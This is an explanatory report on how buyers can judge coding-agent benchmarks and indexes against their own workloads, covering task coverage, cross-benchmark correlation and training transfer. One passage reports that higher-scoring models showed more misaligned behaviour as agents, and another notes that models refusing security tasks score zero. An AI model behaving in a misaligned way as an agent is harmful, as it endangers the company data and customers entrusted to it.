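A company that only wants a coding agent might use Artificial Analysis' narrower ranking of coding agents. According to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, version 2.1 is a plain average of scores on three benchmarks with 322 tasks in total: FrontierCode 2.0 (132 code changes), Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66 terminal tasks) and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA (124 questions about how a project's code works). Each entry is a model in a particular harness with particular settings, which is closer to what a company buys than a model tested in a harness the company will never use.

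The third benchmark consists of questions of a kind that SWE-bench Pro hardly contains. Its weight of one third is high, since such questions made up only 6.1% of messages in the long JetBrains sessions and 18.2% in SWE-chat. The other two thirds go to the same large code changes and difficult terminal tasks as in the Intelligence Index, so short tickets are missing here too.

This index has changed even faster. When it began in May 2026, its coding test was a selection of hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis replaced that in June with DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, then switched to FrontierCode 1.1 in October and FrontierCode 2.0 in November. Scores from May and November therefore cover different work, so evaluators should record the index version with each score.

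Two scoring rules affect how a buyer should read the results. On FrontierCode, a change that passes every essential check scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the less important ones. An average of 46% could therefore mean that anywhere from 46% to 66% of the changes passed the essential checks. The suite also includes security work, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which some models refuse to do, and an attempt that ends in a refusal scores zero. A model can therefore lose points on work the buyer will never give it, so the separate figures for blocked attempts are worth checking.

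### Comparing the shape of code changes

A label such as "new feature" can describe both a --json flag and a new payment system. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) proposes comparing coding benchmarks by the changes they contain. It calculates seven numbers from each task's reference solution, the change that the benchmark's makers supply as a correct answer, and groups the numbers under three axes: Spread (how widely the change is distributed), Novelty (how much it adds compared with what it removes) and Centrality (how connected, active and complex the affected code is).

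In this invented example, the reference solution for the --json ticket extends existing functions in two files. It adds 8 lines and deletes 2 in src/cli/export.py, and adds 30 lines in src/formats/writer.py. The project has 60 directories, 400 import links between its modules, and 200 commits (saved sets of changes) from the past 180 days.

| Indicator | Formula | Value for the --json change |
|---|---|---|
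| Entropy (Spread) | −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) ÷ log₂ n | 0.81 |
| Radius (Spread) | Directories on the paths to the changed files ÷ all directories | 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05 |
| Novelty | Lines added ÷ (lines added + lines deleted) | 38 ÷ 40 = 0.95 |
| Fan-in (Centrality) | Imports of the affected modules by others ÷ all imports | 10 ÷ 400 = 0.025 |
| Fan-out (Centrality) | Imports of others by the affected modules ÷ all imports | 8 ÷ 400 = 0.02 |
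| Churn (Centrality) | Recent commits that touched the changed files ÷ all recent commits | 12 ÷ 200 = 0.06 |
| Mass (Centrality) | Size and complexity of the changed functions ÷ that of all functions | 150 ÷ 10,000 = 0.015 |

In the entropy formula, n is the number of changed files and each p is one file's share of the changed lines. Here the shares are 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 and 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The sum is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.81, and dividing by log₂ 2 = 1 leaves it unchanged. An even split between the two files would give 1, and a 90/10 split would give 0.47. Shayanfar and colleagues set the value to 0 when a change touches one file. Entropy doesn't show how many files changed, since ten equally edited files also score 1.

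Radius counts the directories src, src/cli and src/formats. Novelty depends only on lines, so a long comment raises it as much as a new algorithm of the same length does. Mass combines a function's length with the number of paths through it, and counts the whole function even if the change touches only one line.

To compare benchmarks, the researchers reduce each axis to one number:

1. For Spread, take the logarithm of radius. They leave out entropy at this stage because so many tasks in two of the benchmarks change a single file.
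2. For Novelty, use the value as it is.
3. For Centrality, average the base-10 logarithms of its four indicators. For the --json change these are −1.60, −1.70, −1.22 and −1.82, which average −1.59.
4. Rescale each axis to run from 0 to 1 across all the tasks in the study. A value then shows where a change lies in this collection, and has no meaning as an absolute level of difficulty.
5. Sort the benchmarks into groups on each axis, separating them only where the difference is statistically significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations.

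They applied this to 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite contain mostly bug fixes, while FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench contain mostly new features. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three axes, and even the two bug-fix benchmarks differed on all three. However, the threshold of 0.2 standard deviations is low, so two benchmarks can count as different even when most of their tasks look alike.

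The rules for choosing tasks explain some of the differences, and evaluators can often learn a lot from reading them. FeatureBench deletes working code and has the agent restore it. Each task removes at least 100 lines, so the --json change, at 40 lines, is too small to appear there. FEA-Bench selects changes that add components such as functions or classes, which the --json change doesn't do. FeatBench's rules would admit it, because they select changes that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any. The benchmarks also give the agent different amounts of help. FEA-Bench supplies the names and inputs of the functions to write, but FeatBench doesn't. A company whose tickets specify these details would learn more from FEA-Bench on that point.

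To test whether the profile is related to success, Shayanfar and colleagues ran three Claude and three Qwen models on all the tasks, for 14,922 runs in total. Successful runs tended to be on tasks with lower Spread and Centrality. The associations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible, but they appeared for all six models. The kind of change therefore seems to affect how often an agent succeeds, which makes a resolve rate on one benchmark a poor forecast for another. The ranking of models might not change, though, since the shared pattern suggests that the same changes are harder for all of them. The study can't show whether it would, because it compares the mix of tasks among successes and failures and doesn't calculate each model's success rate on each kind of change. Another limitation is that more than half the tasks come from FEA-Bench.

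Resolve rates also don't measure how many files an agent changes. In 60–70% of the Qwen models' successful runs, the agent changed more than twice as many files as the reference solution. In just over half of Claude Opus 4.6's successful runs, it changed about the same number as the reference. The extra changes may be necessary, but someone has to review them. The two model families ran in different harnesses, so the models may not be the cause of this difference.

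A company can calculate the same seven numbers for tickets it has already completed, put them on a common scale with the public benchmarks, and look for kinds of code changes that the benchmarks lack. A good match shows only that the code changes are similar on those seven numbers, which don't measure how vague the requirements are or how much knowledge of the business the work takes. It doesn't predict the agent's success rate. The method also requires access to the reference solutions, so it can't be used on FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks are private. Outside evaluators have to rely on the averages and descriptions that Cognition publishes. Keeping tasks private protects a benchmark from contamination but makes its coverage harder to check.

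### Mapping benchmarks to occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* classifies benchmark tasks by the occupations and skills in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. This covers office work, which profiles of code changes can't describe. The researchers sampled 10,288 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks, taking fewer from those where more tasks added little variety. They then had GPT-5 match each task to the kinds of work it involves. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

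Computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, had by far the most benchmark tasks, although it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work 0.3%, even though 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. The researchers suggest that programming is overrepresented because its tasks are easy to state and check.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, so benchmarks that concentrate on programming are much closer to the work agents currently do than to the work people do. For a company choosing an agent today, employment is therefore the wrong measure of whether a benchmark is relevant.

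The same mapping shows that a benchmark's size is a poor guide to its breadth. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and covers 13.0% of the study's work domains and 17.1% of its skills. GDPval has only 220 tasks, drawn from 44 occupations, but covers 47.8% of the domains and 58.5% of the skills, the broadest coverage of any benchmark in the study. GDPval-AA, which uses those tasks, was the most heavily weighted part of the Intelligence Index in June and has had no weight since October. The index's main benchmark for office work is now AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks come from four business scenarios. Artificial Analysis still publishes GDPval-AA results separately, and a company with varied office work would benefit from checking them alongside the index.

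## Testing whether headline scores predict the missing tasks

The remaining question is whether the models that lead on a suite also lead on the tasks it leaves out. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes testing this directly by ranking models on the benchmark, ranking them again on tasks outside it, and measuring how closely the two rankings agree. It defines predictive validity as that agreement, but the proposal is still untested. Most of the available evidence comes from comparing benchmarks with each other.

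### Evidence that scores carry over

The usual measure is rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. When it grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

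If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that two benchmarks agree about 80% of the time on which of two models is better, and 0.68 means they agree about 75% of the time. By these figures, a buyer who uses a mathematics ranking to choose a coding model loses surprisingly little.

Agent benchmarks fit the pattern too. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Every pair of its twelve benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the twelve (GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking) stand in for paid work or tool use. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven. Across 96 model configurations, that average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. The other eleven always included three of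 these four benchmarks, which made prediction easier. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, went further and predicted agent scores from short questions that involve no agent at all. Their targets were four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and their questions came from 19 tests of skills such as following instructions, calling tools and mathematics. The method works like this:

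1. Take a group of models with known results on both the questions and the agent benchmark.
2. Pick about 100 questions, favouring those on which results rise and fall with the agent scores and those that capture the broad differences between models.
3. Fit a formula that turns a model's results on these questions into a predicted agent score.
4. Apply the formula to a model that played no part in the earlier steps.

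When each of 14 models was left out in turn, the predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average. They ranked about 85% of model pairs correctly, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

This shows that short questions contain a lot of information about agent work, but not that a headline score does. Song and colleagues chose and weighted the questions separately for each agent benchmark. To do the same for its tickets, a company would first need several models' results on those tickets. By then it would know which of those models to use, so the method would help only with models released later.

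### One number per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single capability number, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose C equals D should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so a new result for one model can slightly shift another model's C. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

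Here is an invented example with two models five points apart and a slope of 0.1:

| Benchmark | D | Model at 150 | Model at 155 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long debugging jobs | 150 | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Tickets like the --json one | 125 | 92% | 95% | 3 points |

The stronger model leads on both, but by much less on the tickets, because both models are near the top of the curve there.

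The formula also gives the model with the higher C a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever its difficulty. If one model is really better at tickets and worse at long jobs, the index treats the difference as error. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very good in its own field. It also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but these help only if the benchmarks in a field resemble the buyer's work.

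The index usually agrees closely with the benchmarks that go into it, with a median rank correlation of 0.90, but the lowest correlation is only 0.46.

### Why the agreement is weaker than it looks

Benchmarks often cover models released years apart, and almost any test will put a new model above a very old one. Suppose two benchmarks rank nine models from three years as follows:

| Year of release | Ranks on benchmark X | Ranks on benchmark Y |
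|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2025 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 2024 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The rank correlation is 0.80, higher than Epoch AI's median. But the two benchmarks rank the 2026 models in exactly opposite orders, which would matter to a buyer choosing among them.

Real benchmarks disagree less than this, but Epoch AI says the effect helps explain some of the high correlations in its own data. METR's time-horizon results, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden work benchmarks, while the average of the other benchmarks explained 77%.

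Zhu then removed the time trend from every benchmark. The main factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true drop could be zero. A general factor probably remains among models of the same age, but 0.73 and 0.79 are not reliable estimates of the agreement a buyer will find when comparing models released in the same month.

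*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) similarly found that the dominant factor in scores on an older leaderboard of open models was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). An approach that separated size from capability predicted scores on new benchmarks better than one based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size. Knowing that large models beat small ones is useful, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two large models.

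#### A second dimension for agent work

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing the general factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second gave positive weight to agent benchmarks such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weight to tests of video understanding (−0.35) and very hard mathematics (−0.26).

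Claude models scored highest on this second component, and GPT-5 scored lowest. According to the post, this is a sign of Anthropic's priorities, since the company had focused on coding agents and that work hadn't also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The second component was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. But *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which used published scores that included newer models, also found that two dimensions describe the data well. If one dimension is skill at agent work, a suite heavy in mathematics and science questions could underrate a good agent model.

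The post raises the question of why a general factor exists. Models may have a single underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and labs pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce the same high correlations, but they have different consequences for a coverage gap. A single underlying ability should carry over to tasks that no lab has thought of, whereas if labs improve each ability separately, the tasks that no benchmark covers may be the ones left behind.

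#### Benchmarks outside the matrix

A correlation matrix can't include a benchmark that nobody has built, or one that nobody runs on current models. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A benchmark of tickets that every leading model passes would not count as unsaturated, although Epoch AI's index does include some older, easier benchmarks.

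High agreement among the benchmarks in a set is also weak evidence that they predict scores on a benchmark outside it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor captured 90% of the variation across five benchmarks. One of the five was HumanEval, which consists of short programming problems. It had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, which wasn't among the five. Some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models, so this one may be due to chance.

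Epoch AI suggests testing the general factor on something unusual that models haven't trained for. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) comes close. Its agents do interpretability research, which means working out what the parts of a neural network represent. Four models had scores on both this benchmark and version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index:

| Model | Index | SAEScientist-Bench |
|---|---|---|
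| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.6 |

The index ranks the top two models correctly but reverses the bottom two. With four models, one such swap gives a rank correlation of 0.80. On two of the benchmark's component scores, the correlation is only 0.40.

Agreement was lower in *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks that require understanding images. Its rank correlations were 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, which are all question sets with no agent work. But its spatial-planning tasks correlated at 0.895 with the physical-world track of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, across 12 models. This is one of several pairings in the paper, and the sample is small, but it suggests that a benchmark with similar tasks can predict results much better than a general one.

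Some qualities a buyer wants in an agent may get worse as scores rise. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared a combined score on two knowledge tests with the behaviour of about 20 models as agents. The score had a correlation of +0.60 with completing tasks and −0.44 with avoiding misaligned behaviour. Neither figure is precise with so few models, but the difference between them is clear. The highest-scoring model may therefore not be the best behaved, which matters to a company that gives an agent access to customer records.

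### When the order flips

When two models have opposite strengths, the mix of tasks decides which is better. Suppose a workload has only long and short tasks. A model's expected success rate is then:

(share of long tasks × success on long tasks) + (share of short tasks × success on short tasks)

Suppose model A succeeds on 50% of long tasks and 80% of short ones, while model B succeeds on 40% and 95%.

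| Share of short tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 51% |
| 40% | 62% | 62% |
| 80% | 74% | 84% |

A suite with 80% long tasks would put A five points ahead. A company with 80% short tasks would do ten points better with B. The order flips once short tasks pass 40% of the work, and a simple formula gives that point:

A's lead on long tasks ÷ (A's lead on long tasks + B's lead on short tasks) = 10 ÷ (10 + 15) = 40%

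The result depends heavily on B's lead on short tasks. If B succeeded on only 82% of them, its lead would be two points, and B would do better overall only if short tasks made up more than 10 ÷ 12, or about 83%, of the work. Even a company with 80% short tasks would then do slightly better with A.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of two older open-weight models reversed between tasks. Qwen3-32B scored 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 7.0%, but on completing half-written functions Qwen3-32B scored 43.5% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 60.2%. At these rates, a team using one model for both kinds of task would complete more of them with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B if completions made up more than about 49% of its work. However, Qwen3-32B was also slightly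 better at writing whole functions and far better at programming puzzles, so the SWE-bench ranking held for those tasks.

### Predicting success on single tasks

Item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams, applies the same kind of curve to individual tasks. Each solver has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, β:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. The standard version of the model estimates a task's difficulty, β, from solvers' results on that task, so it can't estimate β for a ticket that no agent has tried.

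Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted the method to coding agents in two ways. First, they treated an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the harness. This lets them predict how a model will do in a harness it hasn't been tested with, provided that both appear elsewhere in the data. Second, they estimated the difficulty of new tasks from their contents. In one version, a language model grades each task on questions such as how much specialist knowledge it takes, and a regression turns the grades into a difficulty estimate. The grader sees the problem statement, the project's code, the tests and the reference solution.

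The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every success above every failure gives 1. The ceiling in the table comes from a version of the method that was given the results it was predicting. The GSO benchmark tests how well agents can make programs run faster.

| New to the method | Benchmark | Baseline | Best prediction | Ceiling |
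|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Some of the tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The method works very well for a new combination of a familiar model and harness, but on a new benchmark it closes only a little over a third of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Ge and colleagues describe its difficulty estimates for a new benchmark as a coarse first guess. A company's own tickets are in effect a new benchmark, so the company should expect rough predictions at first and better ones after it has run some agents on some of them.

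Even good predictions of this sort wouldn't show which model suits the tickets. The method gives each agent a single ability number, so it predicts that the agent with the higher number has the better chance on every task, as in the Epoch index. It can identify hard tickets, but it can't show that model B is better at short ones. Showing that would require a version with several abilities per model and more data to estimate them.

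The method can also make testing cheaper by choosing tasks based on the results so far. Ge and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified, where a full run costs roughly $350 to $500. Their estimate of an agent's ability before it had attempted any tasks was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, choosing tasks this way and choosing them at random gave equally accurate estimates.

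This kind of testing favours tasks that the agent has about a 50% chance of completing, because those results are the most informative about its ability. A task with success probability p provides p(1 − p) units of information, which is 0.25 at 50% and less than 0.05 at 95%. An efficient test of ability therefore tends to leave out the routine tickets that may make up most of the company's queue.

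### Whether training for one benchmark helps on others

Labs train models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. If this raises a model's score without making it better at anything else, the score becomes a worse guide to the missing tasks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed models. If so, benchmarks would understate the gap between the two kinds of model.

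Shibaev and colleagues tested seven public models that others had trained to do well on SWE-bench. They built three kinds of task from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so any general improvement should have shown up there. They also used LiveCodeBench's programming puzzles. Training had raised the seven models' SWE-bench scores by between 13 and 33 percentage points. On the other tasks, most got worse:

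| Task | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function from its description | 6 | 1 |
| Complete a half-written function | 1 | 6 |
| Find and repair a broken function | 1 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 |

Performance fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the training didn't transfer, and Shayanfar and colleagues cite the result as a reason to look at what each benchmark contains. Six of the seven models improved at writing functions, which looks like a partial exception, but each gain was under five points and came from a single run.

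The test also put these models at a disadvantage. They were trained to work as agents, but Shibaev and colleagues gave them no harness, so each had to answer in a single response. Two of them sometimes failed to follow the instructions. All seven were small by current standards, with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that a SWE-bench score can rise without a general improvement in coding, but weaker evidence about how today's leading models behave in a harness.

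Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, got the opposite result with a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. There were 1,700 tasks, 1,000 of them changes to real projects and 700 of them terminal jobs. An attempt's reward was the share of the requested checks that it passed, but it got nothing if it broke a test of existing behaviour. None of the tasks came from the six benchmarks they used afterwards:

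| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The model improved on all six benchmarks, including SWE-Marathon, whose multi-hour jobs were unlike anything in the training. The gain on SWE-Marathon was only four tasks, but the overall improvement is too large to be chance. All three authors work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they had an interest in showing that the tasks were useful.

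Before training, most failures on DeepSWE were near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them where the specification said and passed all 137. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to finish its work rather than learned more about programming. A model that checks every stated requirement should also do better on a ticket like the --json one, although none of the six benchmarks tests that directly.

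The two studies may disagree partly because of how the models were trained. Shibaev and colleagues trained six models themselves, using example answers to one Django task at a time. All six improved at the task they were trained on, but scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks. Among the seven public models, only DeepSWE-Preview improved on more tasks than it got worse on. Mehta and colleagues report that it was trained by reinforcement learning alone, but one model is too little evidence to settle whether the training method explains the disagreement. The test format probably matters too, since Mehta and colleagues' benchmarks all let the model work as an agent, as it had in training.

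In smaller experiments, training on one kind of agent task also improved scores on others. In *SETA* (2026), reinforcement learning on terminal tasks raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 15% to 24% on translating C to Rust and from 7.5% to 15% on repairing small programs, with four attempts allowed per task. In earlier work from Surge AI, training on office tasks with no programming raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

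Short coding problems seem to be less useful as training for fixing issues in real projects. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) compared different kinds of practice and found that self-contained puzzles helped less than writing documentation inside a project, and that more complex tasks, with more steps, transferred better. The test used 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks, so this is some evidence that practice on complicated work helps with simpler work in the same setting. It modestly supports using suites of hard tasks, at least for coding agents.

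Training that improves a model on every benchmark can still change how it ranks against others, because the gains may be uneven. Mehta and colleagues' model gained about 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and under five on SWE-bench Pro. With those gains, it could overtake a rival that had been ten points ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but not one that had been ten points ahead on SWE-bench Pro.

### Which decisions a headline score can support

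A headline score is good enough to rule out models that are far behind. Shibaev and colleagues, despite their criticisms, say that stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on most tasks when the two are in different classes, such as a leading model and a small one. A headline score is also reasonable for comparing a model with its predecessor. In Microsoft's example, a fall from 85% to 70% between versions is a sign that something has gone wrong.

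A large lead on a suite is reliable because scores on different kinds of task are correlated. The size of the lead would not be enough on its own. If a suite covers a fifth of a company's work and model A leads by 20 points on that fifth, model B is still the better choice if it leads by just over five points on the rest. But a model that trails by 20 points on one kind of task seldom leads on the others, especially if it trails on most of the suite's benchmarks. A lead that comes mostly from a few benchmarks, like Claude Opus 5.5's over Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, is less reliable.

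Headline scores are less reliable for choosing between close rivals. If A leads by five points on the covered fifth, B is better overall if it leads by more than 1.25 points on the rest. Even Song and colleagues' specially chosen questions put about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, and mistakes are most likely when two models are nearly level. Mastykarz advises against expecting a five-point rise in a score to improve one's own results. When two current models are that close, a buyer is better off choosing on price, speed or a small test of its own tickets than on the headline score.

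Unusual workloads need their own test even when the gap is large. Working in a private programming framework, interpreting images, or doing a job where following the rules matters more than finishing may require skills that the suite barely measures. A company can still use the overall score to help draw up a shortlist, but it shouldn't drop a model that does well on the closest available benchmark just because its overall score is low.

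## Short, well-specified implementation tickets

The --json ticket is short, needs only a small change, and includes a way to check the result. Many tickets have only some of these properties. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks for which practising engineers wrote change requests. The median request is 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. A ticket such as "make the export faster" may need only a two-line change, but it includes no target speed.

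It helps to classify tasks separately by size and specification. Size is the amount of work, which researchers usually measure in an experienced developer's time or in lines of code. Specification is how much of the desired result the request describes. The length of a request doesn't reliably indicate either one.

### Where the benchmarks fall

SWE-bench Verified consisted mostly of small tasks. Annotators estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need for each one. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, set these estimates beside the average size of the fix:

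| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | Not reported |

The estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest category, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks are too few to correct the whole table, and the engineers may not have known the projects.

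The tasks were also well specified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers reviewed the tasks, with three checking each one for a clear description and suitable tests. More than two thirds of the original tasks failed.

That put SWE-bench Verified close to the --json ticket on both axes, although 87% of its tasks were bug fixes and only 9% were new features. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of SWE-bench, stopped using it. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination and flawed tests as the reasons and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Neither reason concerns task size, but the replacement benchmarks have had much larger tasks.

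Based on the figures in the table, the average SWE-bench Verified task changes about 13 lines, excluding the three longest tasks. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, puts the average at 120 lines for SWE-bench Pro and 668 for DeepSWE. DeepSWE requires about 5.5 times as much code as SWE-bench Pro, but its prompts are shorter.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which limits contamination. Each task has its own checking program, which tests what the finished software does, not how the agent built it. This makes a short prompt fairer, because the agent doesn't have to guess the name of an internal function.

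Datacurve uses larger tasks because they separate the leading models more clearly. Other benchmark makers have gone further. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks with a budget of 20 hours each, including one to rewrite the version-control program Git in another programming language. In *CrossSWE*, Sun (2026) notes the general move towards longer jobs and bigger changes, and adds the difficulty of coordinating changes across several projects in each of 171 tasks.

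Two other benchmarks of 2026 are more unusual in their specification. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and rewrote the requests to resemble what developers type. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, describes large assignments in which simulated colleagues hold most of the requirements. Together with the invented --json ticket, the benchmarks compare like this:

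| Task or benchmark | Typical size of the change | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| The --json ticket | 40 lines | The wanted behaviour and a schema to check it |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 lines | A bug report that reviewers judged clear |
| SWE-bench Pro | 120 lines | A detailed, formal problem statement |
| RealSWE | As in the two above | The problem, usually without the wanted result |
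| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 471 lines (median) | An engineer's change request |
| DeepSWE | 668 lines | A shorter prompt than SWE-bench Pro's |
| SWE-CoWork | Nearly 3,000 lines | A brief handoff, with the rest to find out |

The --json ticket's closest neighbour is the benchmark that OpenAI abandoned.

### What developers' requests leave out

Kim and colleagues took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, and discarded any that didn't ask for a software change, which left 718. GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of each request into types of information. For a bug fix, the types were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce the bug, the software environment, and anything else. For a new feature, they were the feature itself, the motivation for it, and anything else.

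Suppose a developer reports a problem, "The export command crashes when a project has no records," and adds the desired behaviour, "It should write a file with only the header row." Without the second sentence, an agent might reasonably make the command print a warning and write no file.

In 88% of the real requests, developers stated only the problem or requested feature, sometimes with an extra such as a link. Only 7% of the problem statements in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were this sparse. The tone was casual in 87% of real requests and formal in 94% of benchmark statements.

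To measure whether this matters, Kim and colleagues looked for benchmark tasks whose original descriptions contained every type of information. They found 403 among 1,229 and dropped 22 after quality checks. For each of the remaining 381 (192 bug fixes and 189 features), they produced a family of requests that varied in information and style but shared the same code and reference solution. They then chose one sparse, casual version from each family, in proportions that match the real requests.

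These versions average 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 average for the real requests, while the averages for four conventional benchmarks range from 1,672 to 2,776. So a real request can be much longer than one line and still be incomplete, for example when a developer pastes a long error message without saying what should happen instead.

Seven models attempted the original and the sparse versions three times each, in the same simple harness:

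| Model | Original request | Sparse request | Cost per sparse task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 3.2 cents |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 16.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 1.3 cents |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 6.5 cents |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 33.2 cents |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 18.1 cents |

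Every model did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. The smaller drop for features makes sense because a feature request usually describes the wanted behaviour already. Six of the seven models also cost slightly more to run, probably because they took extra steps to look for information missing from the request.

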